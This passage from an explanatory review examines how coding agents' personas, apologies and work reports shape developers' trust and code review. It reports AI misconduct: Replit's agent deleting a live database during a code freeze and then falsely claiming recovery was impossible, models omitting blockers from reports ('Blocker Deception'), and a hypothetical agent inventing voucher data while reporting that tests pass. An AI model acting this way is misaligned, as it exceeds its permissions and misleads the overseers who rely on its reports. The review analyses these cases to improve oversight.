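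These ratings measure attitudes, which may change a lot while behaviour changes little. In the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, the greetings raised ratings of the AI's warmth by an average of 33% and ratings of its competence by 8%, but barely raised reliance.

### What people want from a coding tool

Users want different amounts of personality for different jobs. In one experiment from her dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) showed 113 people two versions of an agent and asked which they preferred. The more human version used "I", greetings, expressions of emotion and emoticons. For an agent that advised on mental health, 63% chose the more human version, but for one that controlled lighting and heating, 70% chose the plainer one.

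Coding probably belongs in the same category as heating. In a separate survey by Hüholt, people rated coding as clearly more typical of a computer than of a person. By contrast, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that after chatting about everyday subjects such as food, 76% of 1,100 people in ten countries wanted a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. A company that relied on general chatbot surveys to choose its coding agent's voice could give it more personality than developers want.

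People in the ten-country survey also explained what made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how quickly it responded (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. A coding agent that keeps track of a long debugging session may therefore seem fairly human even if it never says anything friendly.

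### Handing over money, choices and text

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether people would trust a more human-like chatbot more when money was involved. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. They varied two sets of features. The first was a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and a variable response time. The second was warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Participants then played a trust game for real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

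People rated the version with both sets of features as more human than the version with neither, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. But it did not receive more points, with a difference of only 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to make an effect of even 0.2 unlikely. People wrote more to the human-like chatbot, by a quarter of a standard deviation. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, which fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that trust depends mainly on competence.

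The researchers emphasise that the effects differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased stated trust and made people more inclined to use AI again. In Japan, the version with a name and informal language but no added warmth reduced both. These differences may be real, but the analysis made 108 comparisons (six outcomes, three human-like versions and six countries), and about five would look significant by chance alone. Each country also had only about 100 people per version. The lack of an effect on money across the whole sample is much better established than any national pattern.

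A trust game measures whether someone will take a risk on a partner's goodwill, which is only part of what a developer does when delegating. *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) came closer with a game in which players could delegate a search. In each round, they tried to find the best of 35 cards, most of them worthless. They could pay to search themselves, with a chance of finding a card worth 40 tokens, or delegate for free to an assistant that could find a card worth at most 24. If either search failed, the player received 10 tokens, each worth ten cents.

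The assistant succeeded 80% of the time in one set of ten rounds and 60% in the other. A player who searched in the best possible way would earn 19 tokens a round on average, after costs. Delegating would earn

10 + 14 × (the assistant's chance of success)

This gives 21.2 tokens with the better assistant and 18.4 with the weaker one, so players should have delegated only to the better one. The virtual assistant had no name or was called Jennifer or Charles, but it worked the same way regardless.

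| Virtual assistant | Delegation when it succeeded 80% of the time | Delegation when it succeeded 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Jennifer | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Charles | 67.7% | 57.7% |

Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference in delegation between named and unnamed virtual assistants after accounting for the correlation among each person's ten decisions. People tended to delegate less to named assistants, most clearly with the better assistant, where delegating was the right choice. Among women, calling the weaker assistant Charles reduced delegation by 13 percentage points, while men showed no reliable response to either name. This subgroup result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

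People saw the named assistants as more human, so the names did work as human-like cues. In a follow-up experiment with 637 other people, names made no reliable difference to how helpful or competent players judged the assistant after ten rounds. But players had little reason to think hard about whom to trust, because delegating to the weaker assistant cost them only six cents a round on average, compared with searching in the best way. A developer who gives an agent access to a live database risks more than that. The assistant also never spoke, so the result applies to names, not to conversational style.

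A persona that resembles the user can backfire too. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 985 people who used either African American English or queer slang. Participants answered hard questions about short videos with suggestions from an AI, which wrote in either standard American English or the participant's own way of speaking. Speakers of African American English relied on the AI slightly less when it wrote like them (0.12 standard deviations) and said they trusted it less (0.19). Users of queer slang felt more strongly that somebody was there when the AI used their slang, but they did not rely on it more. Several participants thought the AI was mocking them. This is a special case, because many people object to a company's software imitating a minority's speech, but an agent that copies programmers' jokes could also seem fake.

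### More prompts and more adopted text

Human-like design increased people's use of AI in a study of writing tasks. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* describes a survey of 1,007 people and an experiment with 397. In the survey, people who saw AI as more trustworthy and more human were more willing to delegate writing to it. In the experiment, which covered personal and professional writing tasks, participants given a more human-like AI sent more prompts and used more of its text, particularly in the professional tasks. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy and more intelligent.

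This is the best evidence that a persona can increase delegation in work that resembles a developer's. It seems to conflict with the results of the card game and the trust game, possibly because the tasks differed. In both games, people made one well-defined choice about each sum of money, whereas writers could keep talking to the AI and get more text they might use with each prompt. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that people wrote more to a human-like chatbot but entrusted no more money to it. A persona may therefore increase delegation by keeping people in the conversation, without persuading them that the AI is more reliable. Setting may also matter, as it seemed to for human-like agents that explained themselves.

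If this account is right, a friendly coding agent would have little effect on whether a developer approves one command, but more effect on how many extra jobs the developer hands over once the first is done ("while you're at it, update the docs"). Oversight could then get worse even if the developer stayed just as careful, because each job would add code to review without adding time to review it.

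Adopting more text isn't necessarily careless. The text may have been good, and someone who asks for three revisions before using the last one may have read it more closely than someone who pastes in the first draft. It is more worrying that participants underestimated how much the AI had contributed, especially in professional tasks and when the AI was human-like. A developer who makes the same mistake may think of an agent's change as largely their own work and see less need to inspect it. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by asking developers, before they review a change, which lines they wrote.

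### Measuring the checking itself

The experiments on personality, warmth, names and human-like design measured preferences, stated trust, delegation or the use of AI output. None tested whether a persona made people less likely to find a mistake planted in an AI's work. They therefore cannot show that a persona lowers scrutiny, and the ones that found no effect on trust cannot rule it out. Two experiments come closer, but both changed how people thought of the AI before they saw its work, and neither changed the AI's wording.

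*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that videos presenting language models as companions, tools or machines did not change how much people relied overall on a fictitious model, Theta, to answer factual questions. But half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. People have to read an answer with some care to notice the contradiction, so their response to it is a rough measure of scrutiny.

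Across all the groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. After the machine video, the gap was wider, at 87% and 57%. These people became more selective without becoming more sceptical overall, as they should under better oversight. The companion video did not have this benefit, but Chen and colleagues do not report that it made people less alert than no video did. In their first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video led to lower stated trust in language models' output than the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

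Rejecting self-contradictory answers did not by itself make people more accurate, because half of those answers were right. The questions were too hard for most participants to recognise a wrong answer, and they agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Developers are in a better position because they can run the tests themselves if a report says that all tests pass and then lists one that failed.

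The other experiment counted the errors that people caught and found that calling an AI an employee can reduce scrutiny. More than 1,200 managers received identical documents with errors built in, and were told that an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee had produced them. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. They also held individual people less accountable for errors, by 9 percentage points, and the AI more accountable, by 8.

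The finding may not apply to managers in general. A 16% drop appeared among managers whose employers had already put AI agents on their organisation charts. These were 23% of the managers, about 290 people, or roughly 100 per label if the groups were equal. They may have been reacting to what an "AI employee" means at their own company, such as a system that someone else has already approved and supervises.

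Greater trust does not seem to explain the drop in errors caught. The managers who caught fewer errors were also more likely to ask someone else to double-check the document. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," said Emma Wiles of Boston University, who led the research, in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Wiles is a fellow, reports that the employee label did not increase AI adoption. A study that measured only trust or willingness to use the system could have missed the harm.

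A friendly persona might have the same effect if it made developers feel that a colleague was already responsible for the work. OpenAI compares Codex to a colleague when it advises developers to treat it "more like a teammate", but that advice concerns the agent's role rather than its tone, and developers may never read it. The managers could at least pass the document to another person, which a developer working alone with an agent often can't do. In a team, the next reader is usually the pull request reviewer, who may assume the developer has already checked the work.

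## What an apology does after an error

Unlike a persona, which affects every message an agent prints, an apology comes only after an error, when the user has a fresh reason to check more closely. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people seemed better at catching hidden defects straight after a visible failure, though this improvement may have lasted for only one task. An apology that restores trust too soon could make it even shorter. The experiments on apologies used drones, robots and chatbots rather than coding agents, and they measured trust or preferences, not how closely people checked the work.

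### The parts of an apology

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) lists six possible parts of an apology. To see how useful each part is to a user, suppose the developer in the earlier example allowed `make reset-db` and the command deleted the shop's real orders.

| Part | What the agent might write | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
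| Regret | "I'm so sorry." | Nothing |
| Explanation | "Line 12 of `config.yml` points to the live database." | Line 12 |
| Responsibility | "I should have read that file first." | The log, which shows whether the agent opened the file |
| Offer of repair | "I can restore the backup from 02:00." | Whether the backup exists and loads |
| Promise | "From now on I'll always read it first." | Nothing yet |
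| Request for forgiveness | "I hope you can forgive me." | Nothing |

An explanation helps only if it names something the developer can open, such as a file or log. "I misjudged the situation" gives them nothing to inspect. A language model does not learn from a conversation just by having it, so a promise to do something differently "from now on" holds only if somebody saves the rule where the agent will read it in later sessions or builds the check into the script.

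A message in a plain register can contain the explanation and the offer of repair without any "sorry".

### Trust that recovers on words alone

Human-likeness can protect trust even before an apology. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. People's trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was larger under greater uncertainty. When the advisers also used human-like behaviour to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

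Resilient trust is useful if people overreact to a machine's first mistake, as they often do when they expect it to be perfect. But when advice keeps getting worse, trust should fall, and users who keep trusting the agent will accept more bad advice. If the repair attempts raised trust in the computer to the level of the other agents, a single apology might give an otherwise plain agent much of the protection against lost trust that a persona provides.

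Kox and colleagues measured the effect of an apology after an error. They showed 64 civilians videos of a walk through two abandoned buildings, with a drone reporting on each floor whether it had detected danger. On the second floor it wrongly reported none, and the viewer came across a thief in one building and a smoking bomb in the other. The drone then either said nothing or, for half of the participants, blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger."

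On a six-point scale, the civilians' average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the error. Trust then rose by 0.80 points with the apology and by 0.34 without it. Participants gave the last rating before they knew whether the drone's next report was right, so the additional gain came from the apology's words alone. Taken literally, those words were a reason to doubt the drone's report on the next floor, because the drone had reported a faulty camera but no repair.

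Among 65 soldiers who did the same task, the apology made no statistically significant difference. Some of them told the researchers that soldiers say "I was wrong" but rarely "I am sorry". The two groups may still be more alike than this suggests. Kox and colleagues analysed them separately, and chance can make the same effect significant in one small group but not in another.

One of the two drones also attached a percentage to its reports, such as "70% certainty". Both groups trusted this drone more overall, and civilians lost less trust in it after the error. Unlike an apology, the percentage came with the report, while people could still act on it.

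An earlier experiment, *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), gave people an expression of regret, an explanation, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, even though regret gives users nothing to check. It recovered more when the agent also gave an explanation.

Expressing regret does not always work, however. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, three of them wrong, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the one on a monitor. Depending on the group, the robot responded to its mistakes by apologising ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promising to do better, denying the mistake or saying nothing. Each group had 80 people.

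In Esterwood and Robert's analysis, the apology had no reliable effect by itself, but it worked better for people who had said beforehand that the robot could have feelings. With an apology, each additional point on the questionnaire about this belief went with a change in trust after an error that was 0.44 points more favourable. With silence, the figure was 0.15, which could be due to chance. This is a correlation, since the researchers measured people's beliefs but did not change them.

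The denial showed a similar pattern (0.32 points), not reliably different from the apology's. Yet the denial was false, and participants could see that the serial numbers did not match. The robot was right 70% of the time whatever it said. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective apology from a robot that can't do better will lead people to trust it when they should not. They also cite work in which a friendly manner made robots seem more capable of feeling. A warm persona might therefore make later apologies more effective, but they leave this link to future research.

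### Explaining the error or taking the blame

People who judge chatbot apologies tend to prefer ones that explain the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a user called Alice pointed it out, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry", the explanatory one also said why the mistake happened, and the empathic one described how it might have affected Alice or others.

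| Chatbot's error | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Preferred apology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | It had ignored a time-zone difference | Explanatory |
| A research reference that did not exist | It produces text from patterns without checking it | No clear preference |
| Nursing or teaching suggested on the basis of gender | Biases in its training data | Empathic |

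Across all errors combined, people liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least. Explanations were most popular when they were specific. If the chatbot explains that it missed a time zone, the user can check for that mistake in the next booking. The explanation for the invented reference applies to everything the chatbot writes, so it also gives the user a reason to doubt the replacement reference. Of the people who rejected an explanatory apology, about 7% said the explanation made the chatbot less credible, and 12% saw it as an excuse or an attempt to shift the blame.

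The experiment can't show whether adding an apology is better than a correction alone, because every version included an apology. Every conversation also ended with a successful correction and a satisfied Alice. Participants chose the wording they liked and had no output to check or rely on. People who enjoyed small talk with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control chatbots tended to prefer explanations. Developers are probably more like the second group.

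What an agent blames for an error can also affect trust. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* found that human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming outside circumstances. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people to imagine getting doubtful advice about fish oil from an AI doctor. Trust recovered more when the AI doctor said it had retrieved inaccurate information than when it blamed the user for providing too little. On average, comforting words ("I'll always be here with you") restored more trust than dosage advice with links to further reading, though the advice did better when the AI doctor took the blame.

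Who caused an error is a question of fact, and if a company trained its agent to give whichever explanation regained the most trust, the explanation would no longer be evidence of what went wrong. Participants in these experiments had no way to investigate the cause, which the researchers had decided, but a developer can check a coding agent's explanation against the log.

### Whether better conduct follows

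An apology would be a good reason to trust an agent again if agents behave better after apologising. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

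Two copies of the same model played each game. The researchers told them how the last round had supposedly ended. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, in up to 30 words, and gave a reason. Both then saw each other's messages and chose a move for the next round.

| Model | Cooperated after defecting alone and apologising | Cooperated after both defected, with an apology | Cooperated after both defected, without an apology |
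|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | Too few cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

Claude was more likely to cooperate after defecting if it apologised. When it had defected alone and did not apologise, it cooperated only 41% of the time. Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised after both players had defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and almost always cooperated afterwards, so their apologies hardly help predict whether they will cooperate.

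Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and the other player had defected, but it then cooperated only about 20% of the time. In the 30 such games where the players knew nothing about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then both defected. In one game, Claude explicitly proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution against treating such cases as deliberate deception, since the model may instead have described the options wrongly or chosen inconsistently.

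In a second experiment, a player could back up an apology by taking over some of the other player's penalty points. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 games, and both players cooperated in all 29. Mistral did so in all 30 games but cooperated in only 18 of them. Claude did so in 14 and cooperated in 5. Even an apology backed up this way can be a poor guide to what the agent does next.

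The models chose when to apologise, so these figures do not show that apologising changed their behaviour. The game also concerns willingness to cooperate, whereas a developer often needs to know whether the agent can avoid a mistake. An agent told to be careful may try again and still misread the same file.

How much an apology reveals depends on how often the agent would have written it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finds and fixes the true cause of an error half the time, and apologises after 95% of errors in either case. Reading the apology leaves the chance of a real fix at 50%. Now suppose that it produces a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code in 80% of the cases where it has fixed the cause, but in only 10% of the others. For a developer who sees such a test, the chance of a real fix is

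(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

A well-known case from July 2025 involved an elaborate confession, false statements and, later, a technical fix. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building a web app with the coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database of business contacts. On 18 July, he wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database", and posted screenshots of the agent's messages.

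The agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part", as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. When pressed further, it wrote that it had "panicked", "ran database commands without permission" and "violated your explicit trust and instructions", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent fully admitted responsibility, and Lemkin could confirm the central part of the admission because the data was gone and the freeze was in force. But the agent offered "panicked" in place of a cause, and the word doesn't identify anything that anyone could inspect or repair.

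The agent also made other false statements. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said it had made up reports and user data and had claimed that recovery was impossible. But Replit was able to recover the data, according to an article about its chief executive's account that is quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of a project, including "any database changes".

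The Stack noted that Lemkin seemed to believe the deletion was permanent. The confession did not win back his trust. He asked on X "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production", and Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust Replit with further projects. The false claim about recovery was probably more dangerous than the emotional language, because a user who accepts that data is gone may never try the button that would bring it back.

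Replit's later announcements suggest a more useful explanation than panic. Until then, its apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a company post carried by the news feed PulseAugur. Any command that could wipe test data could therefore also wipe customers' data. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent and not a lock on the database, because the agent could still run the command.

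Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failures unacceptable, and the company began separating the two databases automatically. Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* also lists one-click restore and work on staging environments, where developers can test changes before release. Replit also added Plan Mode, which lets users discuss work with the agent without changing the code. Replit says in its current documentation that apps on its newer database system get a separate production database when they need one, while users of some older apps can create one themselves.

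### When restored trust is warranted

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes symbolic acts, such as apologies, from structural safeguards, such as third-party certification. Replit's separate databases are a structural safeguard, because they limit the damage from a bad command even if the agent is as likely to run one as before. A developer could sensibly trust the new arrangement enough to let the agent reset a development database again, since the worst likely result is the loss of test data, without trusting the agent's judgement any more than before.

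Trust in the agent itself is warranted once somebody has found and fixed the cause of the error, whatever the tone of the message. In the example of the deleted orders, correcting line 12 of `config.yml` makes this project safer but doesn't help the next one with the same mistake. A check in the script that refuses to reset a live database addresses the cause more broadly, and the developer can test it on a harmless copy. An agent that adds this check and writes "Cause: wrong database in `config.yml`. Guard added to `make reset-db`" deserves more renewed trust than one that writes three paragraphs of apology and changes nothing.

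Withholding trust after a real fix is also a mistake. In a University of Michigan release about related work, Esterwood observed that a robot that can improve after an error may never get the chance. A developer who stops using an agent because of a fault that no longer exists loses its help without being any safer.

The fix also has to match the error. A separate database protects customer data from a stray command, but it does not stop an agent from inventing reports. After an error like the one at Replit, a developer could reasonably allow the next database reset but still refuse to accept "all tests pass" without seeing the test log.

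## How an agent's reports affect the review of its code

When a coding agent stops, the developer has a short summary, the changed lines and the test results. In a team, these usually go into a pull request with a description. A reviewer can comment on the pull request, merge it or close it. The reviewer may be the developer who prompted the agent or a colleague who never saw the session.

The summary and the description are only the agent's claims about the lines it changed. Test results come from running the code, but the agent may have written the tests too.

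### How a summary replaces the evidence

Suppose the agent that fixed the voucher bug opens a pull request with the description "Removes the duplicate voucher call in `checkout.py` and adds a test. All 42 tests pass." All of this is true, but the shop also has a "buy now" button that skips the cart, and customers who use it no longer get a discount.

A reviewer who compares the description with the changed lines will find that they match, and may feel that this counts as checking. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to ask which orders reach `checkout.py` without going through `cart.py`, but the word "duplicate" makes that question seem already answered. The new test doesn't reveal the fault because it covers only an order that starts in the cart.

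Reviewers can reasonably rely on agents' descriptions up to a point, because most descriptions fit the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are consistently very similar in meaning to their changes. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents describe individual commits (the saved steps within a change) better than people do, but people are better at summarising a whole pull request. A busy reviewer is most likely to read that summary, where agents are weaker.

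*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong et al., 2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge when their descriptions didn't match the code. This may be because reviewers notice the mismatch, or because agents write worse descriptions when their code is worse.

Similarity scores also miss an important kind of bad description, one that reports a test nobody ran. They compare the description with the changed lines, which don't show whether a test was run. The voucher description would probably score well.

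### Polite descriptions and quick merges

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (*How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They counted headings, lists, code blocks, emojis and 15 polite expressions, including "thank", "sorry" and "happy to", and looked at how human reviewers responded.

| Agent | Style of description | Reviewers' comments | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
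|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | Few or brief | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, very polite | Largest share of negative comments | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | Longest, and largest share of positive comments | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | Few or brief | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | Most per pull request, mostly neutral | 43.0% | 13 hours |

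Reviewers criticized Cursor despite its politeness, but they still merged its work. Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments often concerned presentation rather than the code itself.

However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of politeness. It includes only five agents, which differ in their tasks and projects as well as their style. Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to accept however they are described. A better comparison would use the same change and vary only its description.

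A median of one minute for Codex leaves almost no time for review on GitHub, where the pull requests were posted. Some developers may have read the changes in Codex first, and others may not have read them at all. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' pull requests in the same collection. A person took part in reviewing only 16%, and AI alone reviewed the remaining 23% or so.

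The rates are similarly low for people's work. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But people reviewed only 6% of the agents' pull requests without any AI involvement, compared with 17% of the people's. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix lint failure", compared with under 2% on people's work. The remaining comments include brief ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so counting them all as human review overstates how much took place.

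### Reviewers who start out wary

In surveys, reviewers say they are much stricter with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

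| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Average number of cues used to judge trust | 4.33 | 3.76 |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

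Most of the drop in the number of cues seems to come from cues about people. For human-written code, 77.9% of respondents considered the author's track record and 72.5% considered the author's familiarity with that part of the software. An agent has no comparable history with the team, so for AI-written code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted it. Only 32.3% considered the AI tool's reputation.

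Respondents also spent less of their review time on the description when the code was AI-written. They ranked eight review activities by time spent, with 1 being the most. Understanding the change's purpose from its description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for human-written code to 4.01 for AI-written code, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

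Most of these reviewers say they start with less trust and ask for more evidence, which does not fit the simple idea that fluent agents make reviewers trust too much and stop checking. If they are right, a warm description has to overcome their suspicion before it can make them careless.

But wariness does not guarantee good review, because a reviewer can block more changes, good and bad, without getting any better at telling them apart. The survey asked about AI-written pull requests in general, and developers may be less suspicious of an agent they chose and have just spent an afternoon working with. About a third of respondents reported the same or higher trust in AI-written changes.

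Self-reports may also exaggerate the difference, because answering matching questions about human and AI work can lead people to contrast the two. Experiments that label one piece of code at a time have mostly found a smaller difference. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Labels described the author as a junior or very senior engineer who had or had not used AI. The author's seniority biased reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not.

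Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues with a similar result, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written did not reliably change their decisions, but they were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complexity may therefore weaken review more than beliefs about who wrote the code do. This matters because coding agents can quickly produce large, complicated changes.

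*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that appears to use the same survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 conversations from real code reviews. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. They may have reviewed the AI-generated code more carefully, or it may have needed more correction.

Reviewers may also misjudge what influences them. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students divided their attention differently across identical code depending on whether a label named a senior or a junior author. They performed about equally well either way, and did not report that the author's experience had affected their judgement. The paper describes its procedure inconsistently, so this result deserves little weight on its own.

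### Explanations that support wrong answers

A pull-request description usually explains why a change is right. The best evidence on the effects of such explanations comes from factual questions rather than code. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions and answers from a fictitious language model. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

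Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. In signal detection terms, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations at least partly made people more willing to accept answers in general.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. This result is less certain because the researchers used contradictions that the AI systems happened to produce instead of assigning them at random. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

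The voucher description resembles a consistent explanation of a wrong answer because it gives a reason for the deletion and doesn't contradict the changed lines. A link to the test log or to the code that handles "buy now" orders would be the closest equivalent to a source. A developer has an advantage over the participants because the changed lines are always available, but those lines don't show what the agent overlooked.

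Sources can also reassure people who never open them. In the experiment, people reported more confidence in their answers when they saw an explanation, sources or both, and they were less likely to ask a follow-up question. In an earlier study cited in the paper, people rarely clicked on source links. A test log that nobody opens may therefore make a change look well supported without improving the review.

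### When users ask for proof

In real conversations, a message's wording seems to be a poor predictor of whether users will question it. In their November 2026 study of chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin found that users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of replies to checkable claims. Both responses were slightly more common, relative to acceptance, after answers that expressed uncertainty.

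The pattern was different in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where the assistant's uncertainty was associated with about 8% more checking relative to acceptance but about 14% less disagreement. A developer who reads "I'm not sure this handles refunds" may ask about refunds, whereas one who reads a flat claim that turns out to be wrong corrects it. These are correlations, though, and an assistant may express more doubt when the question is hard.

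A model that used the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted users' responses somewhat better than one that used 11 features of the answer. Neither predicted them well, with scores of 0.59 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 11 features included doubt, confidence and links, but not warmth or the use of "I".

Questioning was also concentrated in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, in the most sceptical tenth, users questioned over 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), which fits the survey's picture of developers as fairly demanding.

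The study barely addresses how users treat missing information. A user can ask "What is your source?" only about a claim the assistant has made, so if a report doesn't mention the payment tests, the user has no claim about them to question.

### What an agent leaves out

Developers complain about agents that claim to have finished when they haven't, but an agent can also mislead them by leaving out a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

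OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour called "Blocker Deception". "Deception" suggests intent, but an agent might also leave an obstacle out of its report because it has found a way round it and treats the problem as solved. Either way, the reviewer lacks the same information. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. An agent can therefore score about as well as its predecessor overall and still write less informative reports.

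Suppose a developer asks an agent to import a shop's voucher codes from `vouchers.csv`, but the file is missing. The agent creates one with three invented codes, writes the import and reports "Voucher import works. All tests pass." The new file appears among the changes, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for test data. If the agent added "`vouchers.csv` was missing, so I made up three codes", most reviewers wouldn't merge the change.

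OpenAI's tests measured what the models reported, but did not measure whether people missed the obstacles. Still, the effect of the added instructions shows that a company can make an agent's reports more complete without training a new model. An instruction to sound friendlier or plainer would be a separate change.

### Tone or missing content

The final report in the voucher example can vary in both tone and content.

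| | Mentions the payment tests | Leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | "All done, and thanks for your patience! All 42 tests pass. I haven't run the payment tests, because they need network access." | "All done, and thanks for your patience! All 42 tests pass." |
| Plain | "42 tests pass. Payment tests not run: no network access." | "42 tests pass." |

None of these studies compared all four kinds of report. Taken together, their separate results suggest that leaving out the payment tests would mislead a reviewer more than the friendly wording would.

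Experiments on tone, such as whether a system greets users or calls itself "I", have mostly found small effects on reliance. Giving users information has had clearer benefits, as with the periscope voice that marked each error and the clickable sources.

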